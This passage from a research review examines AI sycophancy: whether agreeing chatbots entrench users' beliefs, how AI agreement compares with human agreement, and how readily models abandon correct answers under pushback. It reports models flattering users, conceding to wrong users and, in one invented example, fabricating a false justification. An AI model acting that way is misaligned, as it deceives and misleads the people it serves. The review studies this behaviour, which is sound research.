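This is a good answer to the objection that nobody would have expected entrenchment in these tasks, but it doesn't show that the result would hold for long-standing beliefs. The 110 experts who went on to make a forecast for each task predicted an average widening of just 0.08 SD.

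A harder objection to answer is that participants had nothing personal at stake. Deciding to save more water for the autumn in an imaginary farming task doesn't affect anyone's reputation or relationships. The study did include moral decisions, such as sharing money with a stranger. The default assistant narrowed the gap by 0.07 SD in those decisions, compared with 0.16 in the other tasks, but the difference was not significant. Participants also didn't have to judge something they had already done. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could have stronger effects where people's identity or ego is involved.

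An average can also hide people whom the assistant harmed. If 90% of participants moved 0.15 SD away from their leaning and 10% moved 0.25 SD further toward it, the average would still be a shift of 0.11 SD away, close to the experiment's result. Each participant had only three or four chats with each assistant, too few to identify such people individually.

The researchers looked instead at groups that might be especially vulnerable. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved further from their leanings than the rest (0.26 vs. 0.10 SD, p = .02). This counts against the idea that regular users in general are easier to entrench. But weekly users made up 68% of the sample, so we can infer little from this group about the few people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day. Regular users may also differ in other ways, such as being better at asking useful questions.

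The default assistant does not seem to have been unusually low in sycophancy. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and all of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments. About two-thirds were less sycophantic than the default assistant, and none was as sycophantic as the more sycophantic one. Sycophancy had shown no significant upward trend since 2024. This suggests that most current models would not polarize choices in these tasks. The results are less reassuring about confidence, because about a third of the models were more one-sided than the default assistant, and by the rough estimate above, an assistant that was only slightly more one-sided would start to entrench people. The comparison also covers only first replies, so it would miss models that grow more agreeable during a conversation.

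Participants found the more sycophantic assistant slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the default one. Naveed and Fain also found that making an assistant more sycophantic than the default didn't significantly improve user ratings. But their participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying, so companies may have little incentive to make their models either more or less sycophantic.

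### Why other studies found entrenchment

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once the studies are sorted by what they compared:

| Study | Assistant | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default | No chat | Choices moved away from the first leaning, with little change in confidence in it |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic | No chat | No clear change in choices, slightly more confidence in the first leaning |
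| Rathje and colleagues | Default | Chat about pets | No significant rise in extremity |
| Rathje and colleagues | Sycophantic | Probably the chat about pets | Certainty up by about 4 points out of 100 |
| Batista and Griffiths | Default | The same people at the start | Confidence up by 5.4 points out of 100 |
| Naveed and Fain | Four versions, including default | The same people at the start | Average confidence up by a similar amount with every version, but it fell more often with the objective version than with the default one |
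| Cheng and colleagues | Sycophantic | Critical assistant | People felt 1 to 2 points more in the right, on a 7-point scale |

The first four results are more consistent than the studies' titles suggest. In both experiments where the comparison group did not discuss the subject, a default assistant produced no detectable entrenchment, while an assistant instructed to agree made people slightly more confident. One study used mostly unfamiliar economic decisions and the other used political issues such as gun control, so the matching results are some evidence that the pattern isn't limited to one kind of topic.

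Confidence rose in the next two studies, but everyone in them used an assistant, so some or all of the rise may have come from stating and rating a belief more than once. Naveed and Fain would also have had trouble detecting an effect of added sycophancy, because their default assistant was far from neutral. On one standard test, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the strongly sycophantic version and 54.8% for the objective one.

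The largest effects come from comparisons with an assistant that pushes back. In a small experiment reported in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that supported their opinion, opposed it or stayed balanced. Opinions changed in 33% of people with the supportive chatbot, 59% with the opposing one and 31% with the balanced one. The supportive chatbot appears to have kept many people from changing their minds compared with the opposing one, but made no visible difference compared with the balanced one.

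Whether a study finds entrenchment also depends on what it measures. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the more sycophantic assistant caused some entrenchment in people's confidence in their first leaning, but none in their choices. For example, people can feel surer that they should give generously and still give the same amount.

The assistants also differed in how much information they provided. In the number game, the assistant only supplied a new sequence each round, and a sequence that fits the player's guess gives her no reason to doubt it. In the economic tasks, the assistant could do arithmetic, explain diminishing returns or mention a neglected risk, and it often did so while agreeing with the user. If this explains the different results, an ordinary assistant should moderate people's views most when it can give them relevant information they lack.

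In personal conflicts, by contrast, the assistant knows only what one of the two parties has told it. It can still ask how the other person saw things, but it has no independent facts with which to correct the user. The moderating effect could easily be weaker or absent in these cases. None of the experiments in the table compared a default assistant with no conversation on a real conflict.

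## Agreement from an AI compared with agreement from a person

Someone who takes a quarrel to a friend instead of a chatbot may also be told she is right. A chatbot could still entrench her view more than a friend would, for any of three reasons. She might give the same words more weight because they come from an AI, the chatbot might argue more persuasively than a person would, or it might agree more often. Experiments give little support to the idea that an AI label adds weight. Chatbots do write more than people and give more reasons, but it's unclear how much this affects confidence. The best-supported difference is that chatbots endorse users more often than people do and object much less.

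### The same words under an AI or a human label

In one of their experiments on written conflicts, Cheng and colleagues told some of the 801 participants that the endorsement or criticism they read came from another person, and told the others that it came from an AI. An AI had generated every reply, and the wording was the same under both labels.

Participants preferred replies that they thought a person had written. Labelling a reply as human-written raised their ratings of its quality by 0.64 points and their likelihood of returning to the same source by 0.67, both on seven-point scales. It also raised their trust in the source's integrity by 1.09 points. But the label had no significant effect on how strongly they felt they were in the right. Endorsement raised that feeling by about 1.5 points compared with criticism, and the label did not significantly change this effect.

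This result does not rule out a moderate difference between the labels. The 95% confidence interval around the 1.5-point effect extends about a third of a point in each direction, so the difference between two such effects, one for each label, has a margin of error of nearly half a point. Cheng and colleagues' similar experiment on warm and machine-like replies was about as precise, with an interval from −0.51 to 0.38 for the corresponding difference. The label experiment could therefore easily have missed an endorsement effect up to a third stronger under one label than the other.

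The lack of a neutral group matters less for this comparison than for measuring the size of the endorsement effect. The researchers randomly assigned the labels "an AI" and "a person" to the endorsements, so the two groups would have started with about the same confidence in the beliefs. Their final ratings were also similar, which suggests that the endorsement worked about equally well under both labels. The "person" was an anonymous stranger, though, and a friend's support might count for more, or for less if the user knows that her friend always backs her.

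### Corrections and advice under the two labels

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) also found that a chatbot reduced people's confidence in their beliefs by similar amounts whether it was described as an AI or as an "expert". In their experiment, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, people described a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then argued against the belief over two rounds of conversation. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports that among the 955 participants, confidence fell by about 12 points for conspiracy theories and 6 points for the other beliefs.

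However, many participants did not think the "expert" was a person. When asked afterwards, 45% of that group described a human and 21% mentioned that it might have been an AI. If only about half of the group believed they were talking to a person, the experiment would show only about half of any real difference.

According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, the chatbot in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) lowered belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories among 554 participants, and lowered it more when participants believed they were talking to a human.

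In general persuasion research, AI and human sources are often about equally persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) reported the finding stated in their title, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 people, in which AI and human communicators did not differ in how well they changed attitudes, but AI was less effective at changing what people intended to do.

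Results on correction may not carry over to agreement. People look for reasons to dismiss a message they dislike, and its source is an easy reason to find. Someone who is told she is right has less reason to care who said it. If so, labeling a message as coming from an AI or a person should matter even less for agreement than for correction, but this is a guess.

In experiments on advice, the advice sometimes matches a person's first answer and sometimes doesn't. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, asked people two-option questions, such as which of two cities a photo showed or whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic. Participants answered on a slider from certainty in one option to certainty in the other, saw some advice and then answered again. The advice was based on the average answer of about 50 other people, but one group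 saw it labelled as AI advice.

The AI label changed how often people used the advice by about six percentage points. People used advice labeled as coming from an AI more often for paintings, cities and incomes, where they expected an AI to beat the average person, and less often for sarcasm, where they expected the average person to do better. Among people who changed their answer, the label made no significant difference to how much they changed it. In a further experiment, 37 dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy skin lesions used advice about 30% of the time under either label.

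Advice that matched participants' first answer made them more certain of it than advice that didn't, but Vodrahalli and colleagues estimated this effect for the AI and human labels together. They have published their data, so someone could estimate it for each label separately. Judging by the published accuracy rates, the first answer and the advice were both wrong in roughly 1,000 of the 14,000 or so responses in the main experiments. Because there were only two options, the advice in these cases endorsed the participant's error. Comparing the rise in certainty under the two labels in these cases would be an easy first test of whether an AI label entrenches mistakes.

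Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, gave 118 students advice from GPT-3.5 on 2,828 multiple-choice questions and attributed it to either an "AI chatbot" or an "expert". The students divided their confidence among four options before and after the advice. Zhang measured how far they moved toward full confidence in the advised option, as a share of the distance remaining. Under the chatbot label, they covered about a third of that distance on average, equivalent to going from 40% to 60%. The share was 0.027 lower under the expert label, with a standard error of 0.059, so there was no detectable difference. These averages combine advice that confirmed a student's first choice with advice that contradicted it.

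| Study | What participants received | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorsement or criticism of their imagined conduct | None detected on judgments, though people trusted the human label more |
| Boissin and colleagues | Arguments against a belief they held | None detected |
| Ballot and colleagues | Arguments against conspiracy theories | Larger correction when people thought the chatbot was human |
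| Vodrahalli and colleagues | Advice that matched or contradicted their first answer | People used the advice about 6 points more or less often, depending on the task |
| Zhang | Advice that matched or contradicted their first answer | None detected |

Only the experiment by Cheng and colleagues isolates the effect of agreement, and it concerns moral judgments about an imagined dispute. None of the five studies reports whether labeling the source as an AI or a person changes how much more confident people become in a wrong answer after the source endorses it.

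Making an AI seem more human doesn't appear to matter much either. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people consulted panels of three AI advisers that had either a standard or a human-like appearance. They relied on both kinds about equally, and their confidence rose with both.

### What live advisers say

Experiments that change only whether advice is labelled as coming from an AI or a person keep the wording the same, but a person and a chatbot would normally say different things. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared real advisers. Participants had a chance to win £97 and decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. About 140 people discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, about as many discussed it with another participant, and a third group decided without advice. The researchers did not deceive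 anyone about who the adviser was.

The chatbot affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. These figures include implicit affirmation, such as building further advice on the plan. Human advisers challenged the plan outright in only 3% of conversations, so most of those who didn't affirm it weren't objecting to it, and the chatbot never challenged it outright. The chatbot also wrote 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for human advisers, and was much more likely to share facts and explain its recommendations.

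The chatbot seems to have adapted its opinion to the user. When the researchers asked the model directly how much to donate, its answer was the full £97 all 20 times. In the conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues argue that the human advisers' views resembled those of the people they advised because both came from the same population, while the model's views came to resemble users' because it accommodated them.

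Yet the two groups were about equally confident in their decisions, averaging 82.7 out of 100 with the chatbot and 83.4 with a person. People without advice averaged 78.7, which was not significantly lower than either. Donations also did not differ significantly among the three groups.

This experiment comes closest to a direct comparison, but it could not have detected a modest effect of agreement. The reported statistics imply that confidence could have been up to about four points higher with the chatbot than with a person. The share of conversations in which plans were affirmed was 40 percentage points higher with the chatbot, so even if each affirmation raised confidence by ten points, the groups would differ by only four. The chatbot's facts and reasons could also have raised doubts that offset some of the effect. And because a donation has no correct amount, the experiment could not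 test whether agreement makes people more confident in a false belief.

Participants rated the chatbot as much more rational than a person (5.8 against 4.5 out of 7) and more trustworthy (5.6 against 4.4). Cheng and colleagues, however, found more trust in replies labelled as human. The results probably differ because the replies in their experiment had the same wording under both labels. People seem to trust an anonymous person more than an AI when both write the same thing, but to trust a chatbot more when its replies are longer and better argued.

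Only 64% of participants who talked to a person believed they were talking to one, although the researchers had told them so. Ratings were similar among those who did believe it, so the doubt doesn't explain why participants preferred the chatbot. But it suggests that many people in other experiments may not believe a label that says a person wrote the text.

### How often each of them agrees

Cheng and colleagues put 3,027 personal questions to 11 models and compared the replies with replies written by people. They found that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which is a difference in percentage points. In their per-model figures, people affirmed the user in 39% of replies, while the models averaged 87% and ranged from 77% to 94%. The models therefore affirmed users more than twice as often as people did.

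Those rates cover only replies that took an explicit position, which was less than a third of the total. The counts that Cheng and colleagues publish also allow a calculation over all replies:

| Source of the replies | Endorsed the user's action | Objected to it | Neither, or only implicitly |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| Average of 11 models | 25% | 3% | 72% |

By this measure, the models endorsed users about twice as often as people did and objected about a sixth as often. The missing objections may matter more than the extra endorsements. In the number game, for example, players lost far more confidence when the sequences contradicted their guess than they gained when the sequences fit it.

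The human replies came almost entirely from Reddit, mostly from the highest-voted comments. Only 39 of the 3,027 were by professional advice columnists. Maier and colleagues object that Reddit's norm is to be argumentative, so the comparison may exaggerate how much more sycophantic models are than people in general. In their own study, human advisers challenged the person they were advising in only 3% of conversations, perhaps because people are politer in a private chat or because few people object to how a stranger splits a lottery prize. The chatbot still affirmed people far more often than these advisers did, so Reddit's norms don't fully explain the gap.

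On 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The rate was 56% when the models wrote full replies instead of one-word verdicts. The human rate is 0% because the researchers chose only posts where the community had ruled against the poster, but individual readers would presumably have defended some of the posters. The 51% therefore measures how often models disagree with a community's judgment, not how much more agreeable they are than a typical person.

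Cheng and colleagues tested these models between March and August 2025. Conlon and Schwardmann saw no upward trend in sycophancy, but in Maier and colleagues' experiment, a newer model still affirmed people much more often than human advisers did.

### Whether users allow for the difference

If a chatbot agrees more readily than a person, its agreement should count for less. Suppose a user thinks she is equally likely to have been right or wrong in a quarrel. If a chatbot endorses 51% of people who were in the wrong and 95% (an invented figure) of those who were in the right, its agreement should raise her confidence that she was right to 65%. If a friend endorses 20% and 80% (also invented), the friend's agreement should raise it to 80%. If she reacts equally to both, as participants did to the two labels, she gives the chatbot too much weight or her friend too little.

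Finding no label effect is only partly reassuring. It suggests that an endorsement from an AI isn't especially persuasive, but also that people don't discount it for coming from a source that agrees with almost everyone.

Users may not discount an AI's agreement because agreeing chatbots seem objective to them, as they did to Rathje and colleagues' participants. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, 7% of people whose assistant always took their side spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who got criticism instead, and the difference was not significant.

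Participants in Maier and colleagues' study noticed that the chatbot agreed with them more than human advisers did (5.7 against 4.8 out of 7), but they still thought it was more rational than the human advisers. Among people with a human adviser, those who saw more agreement tended to find the adviser more trustworthy (a correlation of 0.38). The correlation for the chatbot was 0.22, which was not significantly different. People therefore seem to trust agreeable advisers more, whether human or AI, though trusting an adviser could also make the advice seem more agreeable.

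Perceived bias reduces a chatbot's influence in at least some settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions when it had first been portrayed to them as politically biased. The stronger version of this message lowered people's ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness by 0.31 SD. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, warnings about sycophancy barely changed how objective the assistant seemed, which may be one reason they had so little effect on its influence. But users who hear that a chatbot flatters them also lack the motive to resist it that they would have if they suspected it of opposing their politics.

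### The missing experiment

No experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to get agreement from either a live person or a live chatbot and then measured their confidence in a wrong answer. Such an experiment could use two-option questions that many people get wrong. Participants would choose an answer, rate their confidence in it, discuss it with a person or a chatbot, and rate their confidence again. The person or chatbot would agree, disagree or only ask neutral questions. Another group would write down their reasons instead of discussing their answer.

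The researchers would also need to separate the effect of the source from the effect of the words. In some conversations, a person could pass on a chatbot's replies, so participants would get an AI's words from a human partner and the researchers wouldn't have to lie about who was typing. If these participants became as confident as those talking directly to the chatbot, but more confident than those whose human partners wrote their own replies, the chatbot's greater effect would come from what it writes.

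The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that agreement from a person raises confidence by four points, agreement from a chatbot raises it by six, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points. If everyone answered one question, detecting the difference reliably would take about 900 people in each of the two groups that receive agreement. Asking each person several questions would reduce that number.

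Even this experiment would not measure the effect of how often each source agrees, because the researchers would set that in advance. They could measure it by adding two groups, one with human partners and one with AI partners, in which the partners respond as they normally would. A chatbot might be no more persuasive than a person when both agree, but still leave more people confident in their mistakes because it corrects fewer mistakes.

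## When the assistant objects first and then gives in

A user who argues an assistant out of its correct answer may end up more confident in a false belief than one whose assistant agreed from the start. Suppose a user writes that old windows are thicker at the bottom because glass slowly flows. The assistant correctly replies that glass doesn't flow at room temperature and that the panes were uneven when they were new. She answers that she has seen it in her grandmother's house and that a teacher once explained it to her. The assistant then apologises, tells her she is right, and falsely claims that glassmakers before 1900 used a softer mixture that sags by about a millimetre every ten years.

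If the assistant had agreed at once, she might have suspected it of repeating her view. Because it disagreed at first and changed its answer only after she gave her reasons, she can easily conclude that it weighed her case against its own and found hers stronger. The softer mixture strengthens that impression because it is a reason she hadn't thought of herself.

The assistant's second answer may still depend entirely on her own view. Her objection added almost no evidence, because uneven panes in her grandmother's house fit both explanations. Whether the concession should make her more confident depends on how often the assistant gives in to people who are wrong.

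### How much a concession should count

In the earlier example, the user is 60% sure of her answer to a two-option question, and the discerning assistant gets 90% of such questions right (all figures are invented). Its objection should cut her confidence to 14%, because out of 1,000 users like her, it objects to 60 who are right and 360 who are wrong.

All 420 now push back. What a concession is worth depends on who else would have got one:

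| The assistant gives in to | Right users who get a concession | Wrong users who get a concession | Justified confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of right users, 10% of wrong users | 54 | 36 | 60% |
| 90% of right users, 60% of wrong users | 54 | 216 | 20% |
| Everyone | 60 | 360 | 14% |

The objection divides her odds by nine. A concession from an assistant that rarely gives in to wrong users multiplies them by nine again, which puts her back where she started. A concession from an assistant that gives in to 60% of wrong users multiplies them by only 1.5. In general:

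$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{objection} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{objection} \mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{concession} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{concession} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

The last fraction covers only users who got an objection and pushed back. A user should therefore end up more confident than before the conversation only if the concession is stronger evidence for her belief than the objection was against it. Here, the concession is not strong enough even if the assistant, given equal numbers of right and wrong users, gives in to nine times as many of the right ones.

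Of the 420 users who got an objection, 360 were wrong, and a later apology doesn't change that number. But an apology makes it tempting for a user to forget the objection. If she does, and treats the concession as an endorsement from an assistant that is right 90% of the time, her confidence in her belief rises from 60% to 93%.

An accurate assistant can also make most of its concessions to users who are wrong. When it gives in to 60% of wrong users, 216 of its 270 concessions (80%) go to them. An accurate assistant objects mainly to people who are wrong, so few of the people it argues with deserve a concession.

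An objection should lower the user's confidence less on questions that the assistant often gets wrong. If the assistant gets only 60% of them right, its objection should lower her confidence from 60% to 50%, and a concession that multiplies her odds by 1.5 brings it back to 60%. If the assistant does no better than chance, its objection should leave her confidence at 60%, and the same concession should raise it to 69%.

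### How readily models give in

Early chatbots could give in to very bad arguments. In *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, Wang, Yue and Sun (2023) took questions that ChatGPT had answered correctly and had a second copy of ChatGPT play a user who believed a wrong answer. ChatGPT accepted the wrong answer in 22% to over 70% of the examples, depending on the set of questions. In one example, it correctly calculated that four friends sharing seven pizzas of eight slices each get 14 slices per person. The simulated user replied that the pizzas made 14 slices in total, so everyone would get four. Both steps are wrong, but ChatGPT apologised and agreed.

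Doubt about its original answer doesn't explain well why the assistant gives in. The researchers had ChatGPT solve each problem nine more times. On a set of school maths problems, it gave in on about 35% of those it had got right every time, in at least one of two debates. A user who won such a debate could not infer that the assistant had been unsure.

To work out how strongly a concession suggests that the user is right, researchers need to know how often a model gives in to users who are right and to users who are wrong. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured both rates for eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama. They picked multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed, and presented one model's answer to the other as a user's objection. The tested model was wrong about half the time, and in those cases the objection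 was correct.

| Form of the objection | Gave in when the user was right | Gave in when the user was wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another answer with full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | 1.5 |
| Another answer without reasons, in formal wording | 31.7% | 16.4% | 1.9 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 64.5% | 42.5% | 1.5 |
| "The answer should be C." | 92.9% | 75.7% | 1.2 |

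These ratios are close to that of the invented assistant that gives in to 60% of wrong users. After such a concession, a user whose confidence has fallen to 14% should raise it only to between 17% and 24%. The highest ratio across all eight models and six forms of objection was 4.4, for DeepSeek-V3 when the objection was a formal answer without reasons. That ratio would justify raising her confidence to 42%, still below the 60% she started with, and the estimate is based on only about six concessions to wrong users.

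Models gave in most often to the bluntest objection, so their agreement after it is the weakest evidence that the user is right. They adopted the user's answer 84.5% of the time after "The answer should be C", compared with 24.1% after the formal version. Neither version gave reasons. Kim and Khashabi attribute the difference to the blunt version's casual, assertive style. But the formal version also asked the model to take its earlier analysis into account, which may have helped it hold its position.

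In this test, a concession to a reasoned argument was slightly weaker evidence that the user was right than a concession to a formal answer without reasons, because fluent reasoning for a wrong answer also won many arguments. The quality of the reasoning mattered somewhat. Another model scored each side's reasoning out of 25 in 319 disputes. On average, the user's reasoning scored 0.9 points higher than the assistant's when the assistant gave in and 2.6 points lower when it didn't. These differences are small compared with the ordinary spread of about seven points. People who are wrong may also argue less fluently than the models that supplied these objections, in which case concessions to real users could be somewhat more informative.

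Models give in partly because a user is challenging them in conversation, not only because the reasoning persuades them. Kim and Khashabi also showed the models both answers side by side and asked which was more accurate. The models then chose the rival answer 43.6% of the time, compared with 56.1% when a user presented the same reasoning as a follow-up. Seven of the eight models chose the rival answer less often in the side-by-side comparison, while GPT-4o mini chose it more often. Llama-3.3-70B gave up correct original answers 80% of the time in conversation and 43% of the time in the side-by-side comparison.

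Kim and Khashabi suggest that users who want to correct a model should present the dispute as an evaluation in a new session. This would help users only a little in judging whether a concession means they were right. The models' average figures imply that, in the side-by-side comparison, a model is about 1.8 times as likely to favour a user who is right as one who is wrong, up from 1.5 times in conversation.

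The models in this test seldom apologised. Instead, they altered or dropped their earlier reasoning to fit the user's answer. A user wary of assistants that apologise too readily might find these concessions more convincing because they look like reconsidered arguments.

#### Why the rates differ so much

Instructions can change how firmly the same model holds its position. Naveed and Fain tested the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini from their opinion study against a simulated user who repeatedly argued for an incorrect or alternative answer. The objective version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the default with 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic with 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic with 8.7%. All four got 53% or 54% right on a separate set of exam questions without any pressure, so the instructions mainly changed how the model responded to pressure.

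These figures are not concession rates, because a version that finishes with 59.6% correct may have got some of the other 40% wrong at the start. Still, a user of the strongly sycophantic version probably wouldn't have to argue for long. It first changed its answer within two turns on 2,728 of the 3,160 questions, compared with 923 for the objective version.

The same versions seemed much less likely to give in when a test only questioned their answer. The objective version made incorrect changes in 4.2% of cases, and the strongly sycophantic one in 15.4%. An assistant that keeps its answer after one "are you sure?" may therefore still give in to a user who persists.

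Differences between models are larger still. In *PARROT*, Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice. The second time, they added a claim by a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician, that a particular wrong option was correct. Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a very small model, chose that option 94% of the time. GPT-4 chose it 80% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 11%, GPT-4.1 10% and GPT-5 4%.

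Even these rates overstate how often the strongest models gave in, because they include questions on which the model had already chosen the expert's wrong option. GPT-5 switched from a correct answer to the expert's wrong one on only 7 of 1,201 questions, while GPT-4 did so on 698 of 939. The type of question also matters. On 100 difficult questions without answer options, GPT-5 followed the expert 14% of the time. GPT-4 followed the expert on 43% of elementary maths questions but on 98% of questions about obscure facts, which are the hardest for users to check.

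How often GPT-4.1 gives in depends heavily on the test. It gave up about 3% of its correct answers in Çelebi and colleagues' test, but 47% in Kim and Khashabi's after being told "The answer should be C". Kim and Khashabi used only questions on which models disagreed, which are probably harder. They also challenged the model after it had answered, whereas Çelebi and colleagues put the false claim in the same message as the question. To judge how strongly a concession supports her claim, a user would need the rates for her kind of question and her way of arguing.

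Concessions from the firmest models could be strong evidence. Suppose an assistant gives in to 1% of wrong users and 50% of right ones. Its concession would multiply a user's odds of being right by 50 and justify raising her confidence from 14% to 89%, well above where she started. The experiment by Çelebi and colleagues can't show whether GPT-5 is like this, because the supposed expert was always wrong, so a model that ignored every objection, including correct ones, would have done just as well.

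### How people respond to a reversal

No experiment seems to show whether an assistant that objects to a mistake and then gives in leaves people surer of the mistake than they were before the objection. One may exist in research on tutoring or medical advice, where the question matters most. A student who talks a tutor out of a correct answer, or a patient who talks a medical assistant out of a correct warning, could act on the mistake.

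It is not obvious that concessions would raise confidence. A reversal is visible, unlike most sycophancy, and an assistant that abandons its answer after one complaint may look unreliable. On this view, people trust its endorsement less because they saw it change sides. In the example of the user who starts out 60% sure, her confidence depends on what she makes of the reversal:

| What the user concludes | Her confidence afterwards |
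|---|---|
| The assistant gives in to most people who push back | 20% |
| The assistant is unreliable, so she ignores everything it wrote | 60% |
| The objection was a slip, and the concession is sound judgment | 93% |

If the user loses trust in the assistant, its concession doesn't raise her confidence above 60%, but she also disregards its objection, which was the most informative part of the conversation. If her belief is false, she would be no more confident in it than before, but the objection should have lowered her confidence to 20%. A study that measured only her trust in the assistant could make this look like a good outcome.

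Some users distrust an assistant that gives in. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, one participant called the opposing chatbot unreliable "because it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once". But only two people who used that chatbot noted that it changed its opinions, while three found it pushy or rigid.

The chatbot can also change its position substantially without putting people off. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues recruited 266 people and assigned each of them one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether apps should be allowed to sell precise location data. About two-thirds debated the topic for at least ten minutes with a version of GPT-4o instructed to argue against their view. The others read a statement of the opposing view and could search the web.

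The chatbot changed its position more than the participants did. On a five-point scale, people who debated the standard chatbot changed their rating by 0.87 points on average, which was not significantly more than the 0.75 points in the group that only read a statement. The chatbot moved by 1.19 points, and by 1.48 when it had personal information about the participant. Of the 166 debates, 89 ended with the two sides closer together mainly because the chatbot had moved, and 36 mainly because the participant had. On average the chatbot moved toward neutral without adopting the participant's side, so most of its concessions were partial.

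Participants noticed the two sides converging but underestimated how much. After adjustment for the different scales, those who used the standard chatbot perceived roughly two-thirds of the convergence that the researchers measured. Some of this gap may come from the measurement. The researchers asked the chatbot to rate its own opinion after the debate, and that rating could have shifted more than the messages the participant read. On average, participants rated the chatbot near the middle of the scale for being overly agreeable.

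The chatbot often changed its stance on weak grounds. It did so after 40% of participants' emotional appeals. One participant told it that selling location data felt "dystopian", and it moved toward their position. Another, who supported compulsory community service in high schools, said they had done more hours than anyone else in their class while also playing two sports. The chatbot had been arguing against the requirement, but replied that the story showed how compulsory service could "spark a passion for volunteering". The participant rated this reply as persuasive and, according to Jiang and colleagues, reinforced their original view.

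This single case is consistent with the confirmation effect, but the participant might have become just as sure by telling the story to nobody in particular. The experiment's main results concern opinions. Jiang and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were before and after the debate, so their data could show whether people became surer when the chatbot moved further toward their position.

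Jones and colleagues may have suitable data on questions with correct answers. The researchers instructed their assistants to argue for a particular answer, but some assistants may have given in to participants who pushed back. Participants rated their confidence before and after each conversation, and the researchers have published the transcripts. Someone could look for cases where an assistant gave up a correct answer and compare the two ratings.

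Even if confidence rose in those cases, that would not show that the concession caused the rise. The researchers did not randomly assign which assistants would concede, and an assistant is probably more likely to give in to someone who argues well or keeps insisting.

#### Does a reversal cost the assistant trust?

Seeing an AI make several mistakes can lower users' trust in it for a long time. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants bet up to 10 cents on whether they had correctly judged an AI's answers to be right or wrong. The AI stated its confidence in each of 60 answers, and participants learned the truth after each bet. Some participants saw five answers early on that were wrong despite high stated confidence. Their average bet was 5 cents, compared with 7 cents among people who saw none, and it stayed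 lower through the 45 well-calibrated answers that followed. After a single confident mistake, the drop was not significant.

A single concession may therefore reduce trust in an assistant only slightly. The comparison is also imperfect because participants in the betting game learned the right answers. After a false concession, the user thinks the assistant was wrong to object, when its only mistake was giving in. If she trusts it less as a result, she may be slower to believe its next correct objection.

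Holding firm can also reduce trust. Naveed and Fain instructed the objective version of their assistant to keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason, and participants rated it about half a point less trustworthy than the default version on a five-point scale. The conversations were about matters of opinion, and the lower rating could reflect the assistant's criticism or cooler tone as much as its firmness. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that users would reward an assistant for refusing to back down.

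How people interpret a reversal may depend on how the assistant makes it. Sun and Wang expected that a chatbot could seem manipulative if it moved from opposing users to fully endorsing them without a clear justification. They didn't test this, because their chatbots started from a balanced position, but they found that adapting to the user's opinion made people trust a neutral chatbot more and a complimentary one less. If the same holds for concessions, a sober explanation of why the user is right would be more convincing than an effusive apology. Concessions from newer models could then be more likely to strengthen false beliefs, since Kim and Khashabi observed that these models rewrite their reasoning more often than they apologise.

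A user who treats a chatbot's concession like a person's change of mind will probably give it too much weight. Someone who campaigned against a policy for years and now supports it may seem especially credible, because admitting a mistake put her reputation at risk. A chatbot takes no such risk. Sun and Wang note that people have fairly stable beliefs built up through experience, whereas a chatbot can change its stance quickly in response to what a user writes.

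A direct test would need to measure confidence before the conversation, after the objection and after the concession. Researchers could randomly assign people with wrong answers to an assistant that agrees immediately, one that objects and then gives in, or one that objects and holds firm. If the confirmation effect exists, people whose assistant gives in should end up more confident than they were at the start and than people whose assistant agreed immediately. Researchers could also vary whether the concession includes a made-up justification, to measure how much of the effect comes from the new reason and how much from the assistant's change of sides.

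Some participants would abandon their answer as soon as the assistant objected. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that initial disagreement often led people to change their answers, especially in live conversations and with bots. Those who kept arguing would tend to be the more confident ones, so comparing only them with everyone whose assistant agreed immediately would exaggerate the effect of the assistant giving in. The researchers would have to include the people who switched and count them as having little confidence in their original answer.

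## How long the effect lasts: follow-ups, repeated use and real conversations

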